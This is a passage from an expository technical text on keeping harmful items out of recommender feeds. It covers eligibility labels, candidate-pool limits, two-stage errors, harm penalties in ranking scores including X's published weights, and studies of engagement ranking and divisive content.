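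That result may not carry over to safety rules. Yang and colleagues removed identifiers that referred to no item, and a trained model gives those very little probability. But the model may give barred videos a lot of probability if users watched such videos before the platform barred them. Suppose the model gives equal weight to a dieting branch and a cooking branch. In the dieting branch, barred videos have 90% of the probability and one borderline but eligible video has 10%. In the cooking branch, every video is eligible and the best one has 40%. If the program scores before it filters, the borderline video gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the cooking video gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If it filters first, the borderline video gets all of the dieting branch's probability and scores 0.50, while the cooking video still scores 0.20. So a team that adds a safety rule should repeat the comparison with its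 own barred items. The YouTube system avoids this effect because it calculates probabilities before it removes anything.

Yang and colleagues explain that identifiers also change with each model update, so engineers have to rebuild the list of permitted ones every time. A platform should therefore attach labels to permanent item numbers and map these to the new identifiers at each rebuild. If it stored labels under the old identifiers, the wrong video could be blocked. Uber's software compares the number of entries in its files and won't run if the totals differ. But the totals still match if one item leaves the catalogue and another enters. Fang and colleagues say a fingerprint of the full list would be safer, though they hadn't built one.

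### Late labels and missed sources

A new item has no reports and no viewing history, so its first label is based on the upload alone. TikTok reports that in 2024, over 96% of the content its automated systems removed for breaking its rules had no views at the time. This figure excludes videos that moderators removed later and videos that nobody caught.

Sending popular videos back for review catches some of these, but only after people have seen them. Suppose a harmful video draws 10,000 views an hour, the platform sends it for review at 50,000 views, and the review takes two hours. By the time the label changes, the video has had 70,000 views. Delay matters more when a candidate source is reserved for recent uploads, like the one at YouTube, because those items have had little time to collect reports.

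Barred items can enter the pool if even one source doesn't check labels. If five sources each supply 300 candidates and 2% of what each finds is barred, one faulty source adds about six barred items on every request. A team can easily make this mistake when it adds a new source. In YouTube's experiment, the constrained model was added to a feed that already had other sources, so its perfect compliance applied only to its own suggestions. A second label check where the sources merge protects against such mistakes. TikTok says it applies its recommendation rules at different points as the system works.

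### Creators who lose reach without knowing

Creators usually notice when a platform removes their video, but they may not notice when it stays up and never enters a feed, because most videos get few views anyway. TikTok notifies creators when it removes a video. If it makes one ineligible for the For You feed, creators can find the reason and appeal in the app's Analytics menu, but only if they have turned analytics on.

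In *Are you being 'shadowbanned'?*, Shapiro (2022) reported that Instagram had introduced tools that let users see which of their posts went against its recommendation guidelines, which Shapiro described as "at once revealing and vague". In 2024, Instagram said that people with professional accounts could check their eligibility for recommendation in the Account Status menu. In both apps, creators are unlikely to look unless they already suspect a problem.

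Items barred by mistake also tend to stay barred. TikTok's second review selects videos with many views, so it can catch harmful videos that the first check missed, but it is unlikely to restore harmless ones that the first check barred, because they will probably never become popular without recommendations. Unless the creator appeals, the platform may have no reason to look at a barred video again. Reviewing a random sample of barred items would find some of these mistakes and show how common they are.

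Wrongly flagged posts can lead a platform to stop recommending a whole account. TikTok may make an account ineligible if it posts a lot of ineligible content, and Instagram tries not to recommend accounts that repeatedly share such posts. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts overall but 10% of posts about breast cancer, because it confuses medical images with nudity. A charity that posts about breast cancer 100 times can expect ten wrong flags, while a typical account with 100 harmless posts can expect two. If the platform restricts accounts after five flags, it may stop recommending everything the charity posts.

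Better classifiers would help, but some cases depend on context. Instagram's guidelines treat posts that discuss self-harm as potentially ineligible but also say that support and recovery material is allowed for everyone. A survivor's account of recovery fits both descriptions. Whether it helps or upsets someone depends partly on who is watching, which the platform can't know at upload.

There is little public evidence on how often platforms wrongly bar posts. Out-of-court bodies that settle disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved cases, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. This suggests that appeals are worth having, but it can't be used to estimate what share of barred posts should have been eligible, because users choose which decisions to dispute and the figure covers many kinds of moderation disputes.

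### Harm that remains after perfect exclusion

Even a recommender that never shows a harmful item can affect how much harmful material people see. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, built a mathematical model of this effect. In the model, a user either picks a recommended item or ignores the recommendations and chooses from everything available, including harmful items outside the platform. The two probabilities are:

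p_click = s_E / (s_E + c)

p_harm = (1 − p_click) × s_H / s_all

Here s_E measures how much the user likes the recommended items, and a larger c makes the user more likely to ignore them. The fraction s_H / s_all is the harmful items' share of the user's liking for everything available. If the user picks a recommendation 80% of the time and that share is 20%, the chance of choosing something harmful is (1 − 0.8) × 0.2 = 4%.

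Chee and colleagues proved that if users' tastes never change, adding a penalty for harm to the recommender's goal doesn't change the best list. In that case the recommender can't alter the harmful share and can reduce harm only by getting more clicks, so the list with the most clicks is also the safest.

But in the fuller version of the model, each choice moves the user's tastes a little towards the chosen item. Suppose violent but permitted videos raise the click rate from 80% to 85% and, over time, raise the harmful share from 20% to 40%. The chance of a harmful choice then rises from 0.20 × 0.2 = 4% to 0.15 × 0.4 = 6%, although the recommender has still shown nothing harmful.

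Chee and colleagues proved that alternating between finding the best list for the user's present tastes and working out how that list would change them can end up arbitrarily far from the best result. This procedure treats tastes as fixed in each round, so it chooses the list with the most clicks however heavily the designers weigh harm. Their own method estimates how a change in recommendations would alter the user's long-run tastes and accounts for this when choosing the list.

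They tested the method in simulations based on real film ratings, with 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "Severe" in any of five categories, including violence and nudity. Compared with a recommender that assumed fixed tastes, the method reduced the chance of a harmful choice in science fiction from 5.4% to 3.7% and raised clicks from 74.9% to 81.2%. In fantasy, it reduced the chance of a harmful choice only from 4.0% to 3.4%, and the repeated remedy did equally well.

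The size of these gains depends on the researchers' assumptions about how quickly tastes change, and a violent film is a weak stand-in for material that teaches self-harm. We therefore can't use the simulations to estimate how large the effect is on a real platform. The mechanism is still plausible, and it may matter more where barred posts stay available through search, as on TikTok, because users can find them without leaving the app.

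Eligibility labels can't capture this kind of harm, because each recommended item is acceptable on its own. A platform could look for the effect by changing the recommendations for a random group of users and comparing how often they and other users later search for barred material. Counting the barred items in their feeds wouldn't detect the effect, because the count would be zero before and after the change.

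## How candidate generation limits every later check

Eligibility labels keep out only items that someone has already judged harmful, so other harmful items can still enter the candidate pool. If the pool holds too few safe items, even a perfect later check leaves the user with either harmful items or a short list.

### Why reordering can't repair a bad pool

Take a pool of 500 candidates, 480 harmful and 20 safe, from which the system must fill 30 places. A reranker that recognises every harmful item can put the 20 safe ones first. It then has to fill the other ten places with harmful items or leave them empty. With k places and s safe candidates, the smallest possible number of harmful items and gaps is:

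max(0, k − s)

The size of the pool doesn't appear in this formula, so a pool of 5,000 with the same 20 safe items would be no better.

Real classifiers do worse than this minimum. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones would leave 48 of the 480 harmful candidates and about 20 safe ones. If the ranking ignores harm, harmful items would then fill about 21 of the 30 places. If only 1% of the pool were harmful, the same classifier would let a harmful item into roughly one list in 30.

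A reranker can't show items that the first stage missed, even if it is trained on them. In one example from *Training with Missed Targets in Generative Recommendation* (Wang, Shi and Zheng, 2026), a user later clicked three advertisements, but the first stage's 126 candidates had included only one of them. Engineers sometimes add missed items to the reranker's training lists, but the paper's experiments show that this can make the reranker worse at ordering the candidates it does receive, because the missed items compete with them for probability during training. Removing that competition improved the ranking by 7.8% to 22.2% in four comparisons on video game data.

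Reranking looks more powerful in some experiments because the reranker never runs short of safe items. *First, do no harm* (Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) simulates a film recommender that lowers the scores of films likely to harm suicidal viewers. For the most vulnerable simulated users, the share of harmful films in the top ten fell from 9.2% to zero. But the reranker could choose from the whole catalogue of about 3,900 films, and a language model had labelled only 18% of them harmful.

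The same caution applies to a search experiment at the South Korean company NAVER, reported in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026). The researchers collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 queries and added up to 20 misleading AI-written pages per query. When two thirds of the pool was misleading, those pages took less than 0.1% of the top ten places with a ranker based on a language model, and 19% with BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula. The choice of ranker clearly matters, but each query kept its ten original pages, so a good ranker could always fill the ten places without the added ones. If only six original pages had remained, at least four places would have gone to misleading pages or stayed empty.

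A system that runs short of candidates can fetch more if it has time, or reuse old ones. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) describes replacing risky videos with ones the user has already watched for long enough and not flagged. In data from Kuaishou, this made harmful replacements very rare, at least as measured by user flags. The method is less reassuring for a teenager who has watched hundreds of extreme dieting videos without flagging any, because those videos would qualify as replacements.

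### How errors in the two stages combine

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, studied how much of a recommender's error comes from each stage. In their setup, several candidate sources each propose one item from their own part of the collection, and a ranker picks one of the proposals. They measure error as regret, the reward the system loses by not showing the best item:

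total regret = (best item − best candidate) + (best candidate − item shown)

If the best item in the collection is worth 1, the best candidate is worth 0.6 and the item shown is worth 0.5, then candidate generation loses 0.4 and the ranker loses another 0.1. A better ranker can recover only that 0.1.

The experiments used synthetic data and a task built from Amazon product reviews, with 100 or 1,000 possible choices. The ranker used all 400 features of the text, while each candidate source used a random subset to imitate the simpler models of a real first stage. The two-stage systems did much better than a single model with the sources' limited features. With few sources, most of the regret came from the first stage, but more of it came from the ranker as the number of sources grew.

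Part of the reason is probability. About 10% of the choices in the Amazon task earned the full reward, so ten sources choosing at random would include at least one of these about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Likewise, if 10% of items are harmful, ten random sources will propose at least one harmful item about 65% of the time. Adding sources therefore makes both good and harmful candidates more likely to appear, and the later checks have to tell them apart.

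Hron and colleagues also proved that two common ways of training the sources are not guaranteed to beat random guessing, even with unlimited data. One trains each source on feedback about all items, and the other trains each source only on items it can propose.

In one example, three items are worth 1/4, 1/2 and 1 on average. The first source can propose only item 1, and the second can propose item 2 or item 3. The second source uses a model with two adjustable numbers, a and b, that predicts a for item 2, b for item 3 and −b for item 1. If it trains on all three items, a becomes 1/2, but no single b fits both item 3, which needs b = 1, and item 1, which needs b = −1/4. The best fit is b = 3/8, so the source rates item 2 above item 3 and proposes item 2. The ranker then receives only items 1 and 2 and can earn at most 1/2 on average, less than the 7/12 it would earn by picking from all three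 items at random.

Training the second source only on its own items solves this case, because b can then equal 1. In another example, though, a source trained only on its own items proposes the worst of them, while one trained on all items proposes the best. The proof shows that the system keeps losing reward at a steady rate however much data it collects. It covers linear models in constructed cases, so it establishes that the failure is possible but not how common it is. Hron and colleagues had no access to a production system, and their setup shows only one item per request.

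In *CASP*, Chapagain (2026) proves that if a team picks the candidate generator with the best retrieval score and ignores what the ranker could do with its candidates, the loss can be as large as the highest possible reward. So a team can't judge a first stage's safety by its retrieval score alone, because a generator that finds nearly everything a user would click may still give the later checks a pool they can't use.

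### What the first stage has to guarantee

A similar problem arises in fairness research. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, Wang and Joachims (2022) consider a shop that wants small businesses to receive a fair share of attention. If the first stage drops most of the small businesses' products, the remaining set may be "irrecoverably unfair", because the ranker can't add back products it never receives.

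One solution is to pass the top t items from each group and choose t so that enough relevant ones get through. The system uses feedback from users to estimate how many relevant items each value of t would deliver, then calculates a cautious lower limit for each estimate. It picks the smallest t whose lower limit reaches the target. If the target is 3.5 relevant items and passing 12 gives an estimate of 3.8 but a lower limit of only 3.3, the system has to pass more than 12.

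Checking many values of t makes it more likely that a limit will be too high by chance. One version of the method corrects for this by making each limit stricter. The other also requires every larger t under consideration to meet the target. Wang and Joachims proved that, for each group, both versions reach the target average with at least a chosen probability, even if the relevance model is biased.

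A test of the method used 30,000 search queries with simulated clicks and treated pages with no recorded clicks as the disadvantaged group. The relevance model was made less and less accurate for that group, with 50 runs per setting. Only the two proposed rules always passed enough relevant pages from the group, but they did so by passing more candidates, which the ranker then has to process.

Part of this carries over to safety. A team can treat safe, relevant items as a group and use the method to guarantee that enough of them reach the ranker. But safety also requires a limit on harm, so the pool has to meet two conditions:

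safe, relevant candidates ≥ places to fill

harmful candidates × (1 − later catch rate) ≤ harmful items the team will tolerate

If a candidate pool contains five harmful items and later checks catch 90% of them, an average of 0.5 get through, though some of these may rank too low for anyone to see. To reduce that average to 0.1, the team can cut the number of harmful candidates to one or raise the catch rate of the later checks to 98%.

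The two conditions can conflict. The fairness method responds to uncertainty by passing more items, which never reduces the number of relevant ones but can add harmful ones. Only 4% of candidates in the earlier pool were safe. At that rate, finding 30 safe items takes about 750 candidates, 720 of them harmful. Later checks that catch 90% of harmful items would then let through 72 instead of 48. Changing the size of the pool can't solve this problem, so the first stage has to select different items.

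The fairness guarantee also applies to an average over all requests, so it can hold even when a few users' pools contain hardly any safe items. A safety team would need to set the target separately for those users. Wang and Joachims assume that each item's group is known. A harm classifier only estimates whether an item is safe, so the guarantee would cover items labelled safe, some of which are harmful.

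An item that the first stage drops cannot return later in the same request. This is a loss when the item is a relevant product from a small business, but it protects the user when the item is harmful, because no later check can let it through by mistake.

### What Pinterest gained by changing both stages

Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, has measured the effect of changing both candidate generation and reranking. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes its work to show people with a range of skin tones in fashion and beauty results. The main measure was the share of queries whose top results included every skin tone range. The candidate pool sets an upper limit on this share. If the pool contains every range for only 60% of queries, reranking can't raise the share above 60%.

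The ranking stage first took items from each skin tone range in turn, and later used a method that balances variety against each item's score. The retrieval changes differed by surface. In the feed for new users, the system fetched extra candidates and selected a varied subset. For related products, it kept the best matches from each range in separate buckets so that they weren't dropped when it merged results from different machines. In search, it required a minimum share of candidates to meet a chosen condition.

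| Surface | Gain from a ranking change | Further gain from a retrieval change |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 250% | 14% |
| Related products | 270% | 8% in the pool, about 1% in the final list |
| New users' feed | 650% | 63% |

These are relative changes in the diversity measure from separate experiments, each lasting at least three weeks. Silva and colleagues warn against comparing surfaces because their users and collections differ. Within each surface, though, the ranking change made a much larger difference, so the original pools must already have contained a good deal of variety that the ranker wasn't using. The related products result shows that improving the pool may achieve little if the ranker doesn't use the added variety.

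A pipeline could apply the bucket method to safety by reserving part of the pool for items that have passed a strict check. If 100 of the 500 places went to such items, the reranker would have enough of them to fill a list of 30 even if everything else were harmful. The reserved items would also have to suit the user, or the ranker would put them at the bottom.

A later Pinterest project, *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), addressed the difficulty new posts have competing with older ones. It compared how many new posts entered each stage with how many survived it. In recommendations related to a chosen post, new posts reached the ranker at about the same rate as old ones, but the ranker put most of them too low. In search, the losses began at retrieval. To check whether the collection simply had too few relevant new posts, the team fetched far more new posts than usual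 for a sample of queries and found enough relevant ones. A safety team could run the same test for users with bad candidate pools by counting the safe, relevant items that a deeper search finds.

The project increased views of new posts by 350% through improvements to both retrieval and ranking. On the related posts surface, a separate collection of promising new items raised engagement with little-seen posts by 16.9%, and better inputs to the ranking model raised it by 18.5%. The team worked on retrieval first and turned to ranking once enough new posts were reaching it. Safety work may need the same order when the candidate pool has too few safe items, because even a better reranker can only choose from the items it receives.

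### How the first stage comes to favour harmful clusters

Training on engagement places the vectors of items close together when the same people choose them. *Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection* (2025) shows this with Amazon book data. After training, the vectors of closely connected users and books form visible clusters, and users are more likely to receive recommendations from their own cluster. If a platform has 480 extreme dieting videos that the same group watches, the search may return all 480 to a user near the middle of that cluster before it reaches anything else.

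Clusters can also mix helpful items with harmful ones. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) notes that recommenders may associate videos promoting eating disorders with videos about recovery. The two kinds of video share vocabulary and probably some viewers, so someone looking for support could receive the material they are trying to avoid.

Using several vectors per user may help, because one interest is then less likely to fill the whole pool. *Synergizing Implicit and Explicit User Interests* (2025) describes a system of this kind that increased engagement and variety in tests at Pinterest. Greater variety does not ensure safety, however, because a user with two harmful interests could receive candidates from both.

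Facebook's group search is an example of this problem. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Integrity and Junkiness Failure Handling for Embedding-based Retrieval*, asked people to rate results for 15,000 queries. About 70% of the bad results came from a two-tower model trained on search logs. Most of the model's bad results were only irrelevant, but 25% were misinformation, untrustworthy or offensive. The model's 70% share of bad results is less striking than it looks, because its use in group search was also high, rising from 60% to 70% by the end of 2022.

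The team tried stricter similarity thresholds, which made results more relevant but reduced the measure of sessions with unsuitable results by only about 1%. Removing known harmful groups from the index reduced that measure by 10.8%. The difference makes sense because a similarity threshold removes only poor matches, and a harmful group can match a query very closely.

Training the first stage to imitate the ranker, as Instagram has done, transfers a safety signal only if the copied score contains one. For example, if a harmful video has an engagement score of 0.9 and a safe one has 0.6, a ranker that subtracts 0.5 for harm will place the safe video first, 0.6 to 0.4. A first stage that copies these final scores can learn the same order if its simpler inputs are enough to identify the harmful video. But it will rank the harmful video higher if it copies only the engagement scores, or if the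 penalty comes later, at reranking, because in both cases the copied scores don't include the penalty. If enough harmful videos score 0.9 to fill the candidate pool, the safe video never reaches the stage that applies the penalty.

### Why first-stage errors don't correct themselves

Users can report only what they see. If one viewer in 1,000 reports a harmful video, 5,000 views will produce about five reports, but ten views have only a 1% chance of producing any. A video that candidate generation never selects gets no reports, so the platform can't use that lack of reports to judge whether the video is safe.

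*DUET* (2025) explains that models for the early ranking stages learn from the few items users saw, yet have to score thousands of candidates per request, most of which have no feedback. Reports may eventually expose a harmful item that the first stage wrongly passed, but users can't click on a safe item it wrongly dropped, so the next version of the model has no evidence that the item should have been kept.

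The error can even grow. Gudmundsson and colleagues explain that a system that underrates new posts shows fewer of them and so collects less data about them, and that giving the remaining data more weight isn't enough to solve the problem. The same could happen to safe videos near a harmful cluster. If the harmful videos fill the pool, they also get the clicks, which makes the next model even more likely to choose them.

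Harmful items that the first stage happens to leave out are also a risk, because they stay in the collection unreported and a new candidate generator may suddenly retrieve them. Logs from the old system are a poor guide to what the new one will show. If the old system showed an item in 1% of requests and the new one would show it in 50%, an estimate from the logs has to count each past showing 50 times, so a few unusual responses can distort the result. Chapagain's method lowers the scores of systems that rely heavily on so little evidence. If the old system never showed the item, no weighting of the logs can help, so the guarantee that Wang and Joachims derive from user feedback requires every item under consideration to have some chance of being seen.

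Some teams estimate labels for items that users haven't seen. *Generative Pseudo-Labeling for Pre-Ranking with LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to help predict which of these items a user would like. These labels let the early model train on the full range of candidates, but they estimate interest rather than harm and may repeat the language model's mistakes.

Another option is to show little-seen items on purpose. Pinterest adds a bonus to an item's score that shrinks as its views increase:

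bonus = α / √(1 + β × views)

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, an unseen item gets a bonus of 0.1, an item with 300 views gets 0.05, and one with 9,900 views gets 0.01. This creates a safety problem because the largest bonus goes to the items users have had the fewest chances to report. Pinterest removes low-quality and rule-breaking posts before it chooses which new ones to promote, and any platform using such a bonus needs a similar check first.

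Reviewing a random sample of items outside the candidate pool would show roughly how many are harmful without exposing users to them. It can also uncover wrongly barred items. But a reviewer can't tell whether a particular user would have liked a safe item, so the platform still needs to show users some unfamiliar items to find out.

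## Lowering harmful items in the ranking score

Once the candidate pool contains enough safe items, the ranking stage can put them ahead of the harmful ones. Platforms usually do this by lowering a suspect item's score. The item stays available, but it has to be more engaging than competing items to reach the top. Lowering the score suits material that is lawful or may not be harmful, and it works only if the penalty is large enough and the harm estimate is accurate.

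### The penalty formula

The usual score adds up predicted user actions and subtracts a penalty for harm:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … − λh

As in Instagram's formula, each p is the predicted probability of a user action and each w is that action's weight. The term h is the harm classifier's estimate of whether the item is harmful. The penalty weight λ (lambda) sets how much that estimate counts.

Suppose item A has an engagement total of 0.60 and a harm estimate of 0.30, while item B has 0.40 and 0.01. Without a penalty, A comes first. At λ = 0.5 it still leads, by 0.45 to 0.395. At λ = 1, B leads by 0.39 to 0.30. The two items tie at

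λ = (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.30 − 0.01) ≈ 0.69

The tie point depends on both items. If A's engagement total were 0.90, λ would have to exceed about 1.72 for B to rank first. No fixed penalty weight can guarantee that a harmful item ranks below a safe one, because a harmful item may be engaging enough to outweigh the penalty.

If the harm estimates are accurate, the weight λ is the amount of engagement a platform will give up to avoid showing one harmful item. A video that encourages suicide does more damage than a misleading headline, so each class of harm needs its own weight.

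Some systems don't estimate harm separately. AlgoMaster, a teaching site for software engineers, describes a score that subtracts the predicted probability that the viewer will hide or report the post. This takes little extra work, because the model that predicts likes can also predict reports. But it measures what viewers object to, which may not be what harms them.

### Subtracting, multiplying or cutting off

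A team can multiply the score by a demotion factor instead of subtracting a penalty. An earlier version of X's algorithm cut the reach of posts with "offensive" text by 80%, according to Social Media Today. If the cut applied directly to the score, the factor was 0.2. The factor can also vary with the harm estimate h, for example (1 − h)². The third option is a hard cut-off, which removes every item whose harm estimate exceeds a threshold.

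The three methods react differently when the estimate is wrong. An estimate is well calibrated if about 30% of the items rated 0.30 turn out to be harmful. Suppose 0.30 is the right figure for item A, but the classifier may report 0.10 or 0.50 instead:

| Method | Item B | A rated 0.10 | A rated 0.30 | A rated 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract h (λ = 1) | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Multiply by (1 − h)² | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
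| Remove if h is above 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Removed | Removed |

A wins under all three methods when the classifier underestimates its harm, but the cut-off does worst because it applies no penalty. When the classifier overestimates the harm, the cut-off gives the same result as it would with the correct estimate, while the other two methods push A too far down. Errors near the threshold matter most for a cut-off. If an item's estimate rises from 0.24 to 0.26, a cut-off removes it, whereas subtraction lowers its score by only another 0.02.

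If a classifier reports half the true probability for every item, the team can easily correct for this by doubling either the estimates or λ. Errors that vary across items are harder to correct. Suppose the classifier is accurate in English but rates Tagalog posts at 0.10 when the true probability is 0.30. λ would have to exceed 2.2 to put B ahead of a Tagalog version of item A, and an English post rated 0.30 would then lose 0.67 points. It is better to calibrate each language separately before applying any penalty.

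Subtraction also depends on the scale of the engagement total. If a new model doubles every total, A scores 1.20 − 0.30 = 0.90 at λ = 1 and overtakes B, which scores 0.79. The penalty is now half as strong relative to engagement, even though the safety rule hasn't changed. A demotion factor keeps its strength because doubling both totals leaves their ratio unchanged. However, it moves items with negative scores up instead of down. For example, multiplying −0.4 by 0.5 gives −0.2.

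### What X's published weights do

X has published an unusually detailed example of a ranking formula with penalties. It released new code for its For You feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The documentation in the company's code repository, as X (2026) had it in May, describes a weighted sum of predicted actions. The release of 13 August added the weights themselves, which Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, listed for a Russian security news site:

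| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sharing the post by copying its link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending it in a private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468, many users concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. Malk wrote in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that "One report can destroy your entire post", and similar summaries were widely shared. The day after the release, X's developers added a comment to the code to correct this reading.

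The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of the likes or reports a post has already received. According to the comment, as Antipov relates it, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it. The predicted like adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the score, and the predicted report subtracts 234 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.012. With a small weight, the report term would have almost no effect.

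Past reports still affect ranking indirectly, because the model learns from them. Antipov says they mainly affect recommendations to people who behave like those who reported the post, and only if the reporters saw the post in their home feed. A group that shares a link to a post in a chat and reports it together should therefore have little effect on the post's ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the same code, adds that such a campaign could still influence moderation and other systems outside the formula.

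The ratio of 468 shows how precise the report predictions have to be. If the model overestimates the chance of a report by 0.01 percentage points, the score falls by 0.0234. Overestimating the chance of a like by almost five percentage points would raise it by the same amount. Reports are also rare, so the model has few examples from which to learn such small probabilities.

X has changed some of the weights since August. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by early December a like counted for 0.708 and "not interested" for −55.72, while the weights for muting, blocking and reporting had not changed. One predicted report therefore weighed as much as about 330 predicted likes, down from 468. This illustrates the scale problem, since the penalty for reports fell by 29% relative to likes even though its own weight stayed the same.

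### Bad scores and unfamiliar accounts

When a post's predicted penalties exceed its predicted benefits, X compresses the negative total into a narrow range just above zero. skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring* reproduces the function from an earlier 2026 version of the code:

if total < 0: new score = (total + N) / W × c

otherwise: new score = total + c

N and W are sums of weights, and c is a small constant. With invented values of N = 400, W = 500 and c = 0.1, a post at −4 gets 0.079, a much worse one at −40 gets 0.072, and a post at +0.05 gets 0.15. Posts with negative scores therefore keep their order but start below all the others. Keeping every score positive also avoids the problem of multiplying negative numbers when X applies several multipliers afterwards.

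Compression demotes posts but does not remove them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a feed that gathers a few thousand candidates and selects 50. If 200 candidates have positive totals, posts with negative totals have little chance of appearing. If only 30 have positive totals, up to 20 of the 50 places could go to posts the viewer is predicted to dislike. X's visibility filter, which runs after ranking, may then remove some of them.

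One of the later multipliers cuts a post's score to 75% if the viewer doesn't follow the account that posted it. Before the discount, a stranger's post needs a score a third higher than a followed account's original post to rank level with it. The discount makes some sense for safety, because the viewer never chose the stranger, but it ignores harm. It lowers the score of a stranger's cooking tip but not that of a dangerous original post from a followed account. It also applies to replies and reposts from followed accounts, so it is probably meant as much for relevance as for protection.

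X has also built ways to discount engagement that it distrusts. Mick reports that in November the company added labels for posts that fish for replies, initially switched off, and that it has checked them when building feeds since a release in early December. X says predicted replies don't count towards a labelled post's ranking. With the August weights, the score of a labelled post with a 5% chance of a like and a 10% chance of a reply would drop from 0.525 to 0.025. Mick couldn't confirm that the final switch was on. A second mechanism, which is definitely off, would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they showed what X calls "negativity", meaning more than seven reposts per 100 likes or an unusual number of link clicks.

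Removing the reward in this way could work for some harms too. If a classifier finds that a post insults a group of people, the ranker could ignore the replies the post is likely to provoke and still count its likes. Provoking replies would then not raise the post's rank, and the team wouldn't have to guess how large a penalty would outweigh them.

### Harm that a willing viewer never reports

Lowering a post's score when a user is likely to report it protects people from posts they would object to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, an analysis of Twitter's published code, supports the high weight on negative feedback because it let users teach the system what they didn't want. Similarly, choosing "Show less" on Facebook temporarily lowers the score of a post and others like it, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations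 AI system*.

This does nothing for someone who wants the harmful item. Consider an extreme dieting post and two viewers, with invented probabilities and X's August weights:

| Predicted action | Teenager drawn to such posts | Viewer who dislikes them |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 20% | 1% |
| Copy the link | 1% | 0.1% |
| Not interested | 0.1% | 2% |
| Report | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Score from these four terms | 0.26 | −1.07 |

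The formula keeps the post away from the viewer who would have scrolled past it and recommends it to the one it may hurt. If worried adults report the post, that does little to protect the teenager, because their reports mostly change recommendations for people who behave like those adults. The same problem arises with extremist propaganda shown to sympathisers, and with scams, which victims rarely report before they have lost money.

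Such harms need an estimate based on the item itself, with a weight that doesn't shrink when the viewer is keen to see it. If the dieting post had a harm estimate of 0.6 and a penalty weight of 1, the teenager's score would fall from 0.26 to −0.34. People also report political opponents and irritating celebrities, so a formula that relies on reports instead of a separate harm estimate can demote harmless posts simply because they annoy a particular viewer.

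### How engagement ranking changes what people see

A harm penalty matters more if the rest of the formula favours harmful material. It plausibly does, since an angry reply earns a post as many points as a friendly one. A researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* (2026) argued that X's owner does not need to program in any political slant, because a model trained on engagement learns by itself that anger keeps people on the platform.

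The best-known test is *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* by Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues (2025). In February 2023, they collected the top posts from two versions of 806 users' Twitter timelines, one ranked by the platform's algorithm and one in reverse chronological order, and asked the users to rate them. Among the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those posts.

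That audit compares two feeds for the same person, so differences between users can't explain the result. The gaps are modest. More than half of the political posts in the chronological timeline were already angry, and the algorithm raised that share by ten percentage points.

A newer study suggests that the problem persisted after Twitter became X. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes how researchers asked 715 X users about 19 personal values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and compared the answers with posts in each user's Following and For You feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts that matched them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* quotes the paper's finding that posts from followed accounts did reflect users' values.

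A post can clash with someone's values without harming them. A tolerant person who reads a well-argued case for stricter borders may be annoyed but better informed. The study supports the narrower conclusion that engagement is a poor measure of what people would choose to see. The study's browser extension reorders the feed by the values users state, though lead author Ziv Epstein warns that this could merely echo people's tastes. Milli and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they ranked posts by what users said they wanted. Angry posts became rarer, but the feed might also have shielded people from opposing views.

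Evidence about attitudes is more mixed. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 American users, published in *Nature* in 2026, X's algorithmic feed moved political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the shift remained after people went back to a chronological feed, according to OECD's *X's Algorithm Shifts Users Toward Conservative Political Views, Study Finds* (2026). A shift in opinion is not a safety failure, but if harmful material has equally lasting effects, demoting it after people have seen it will not undo them.

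Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues found no such shift on Facebook and Instagram in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). They gave some users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election and compared them with users who kept the normal feed, with samples of more than 20,000 people on each platform. Political polarisation and knowledge did not change significantly. The chronological feed showed users less uncivil content on Facebook but more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms.

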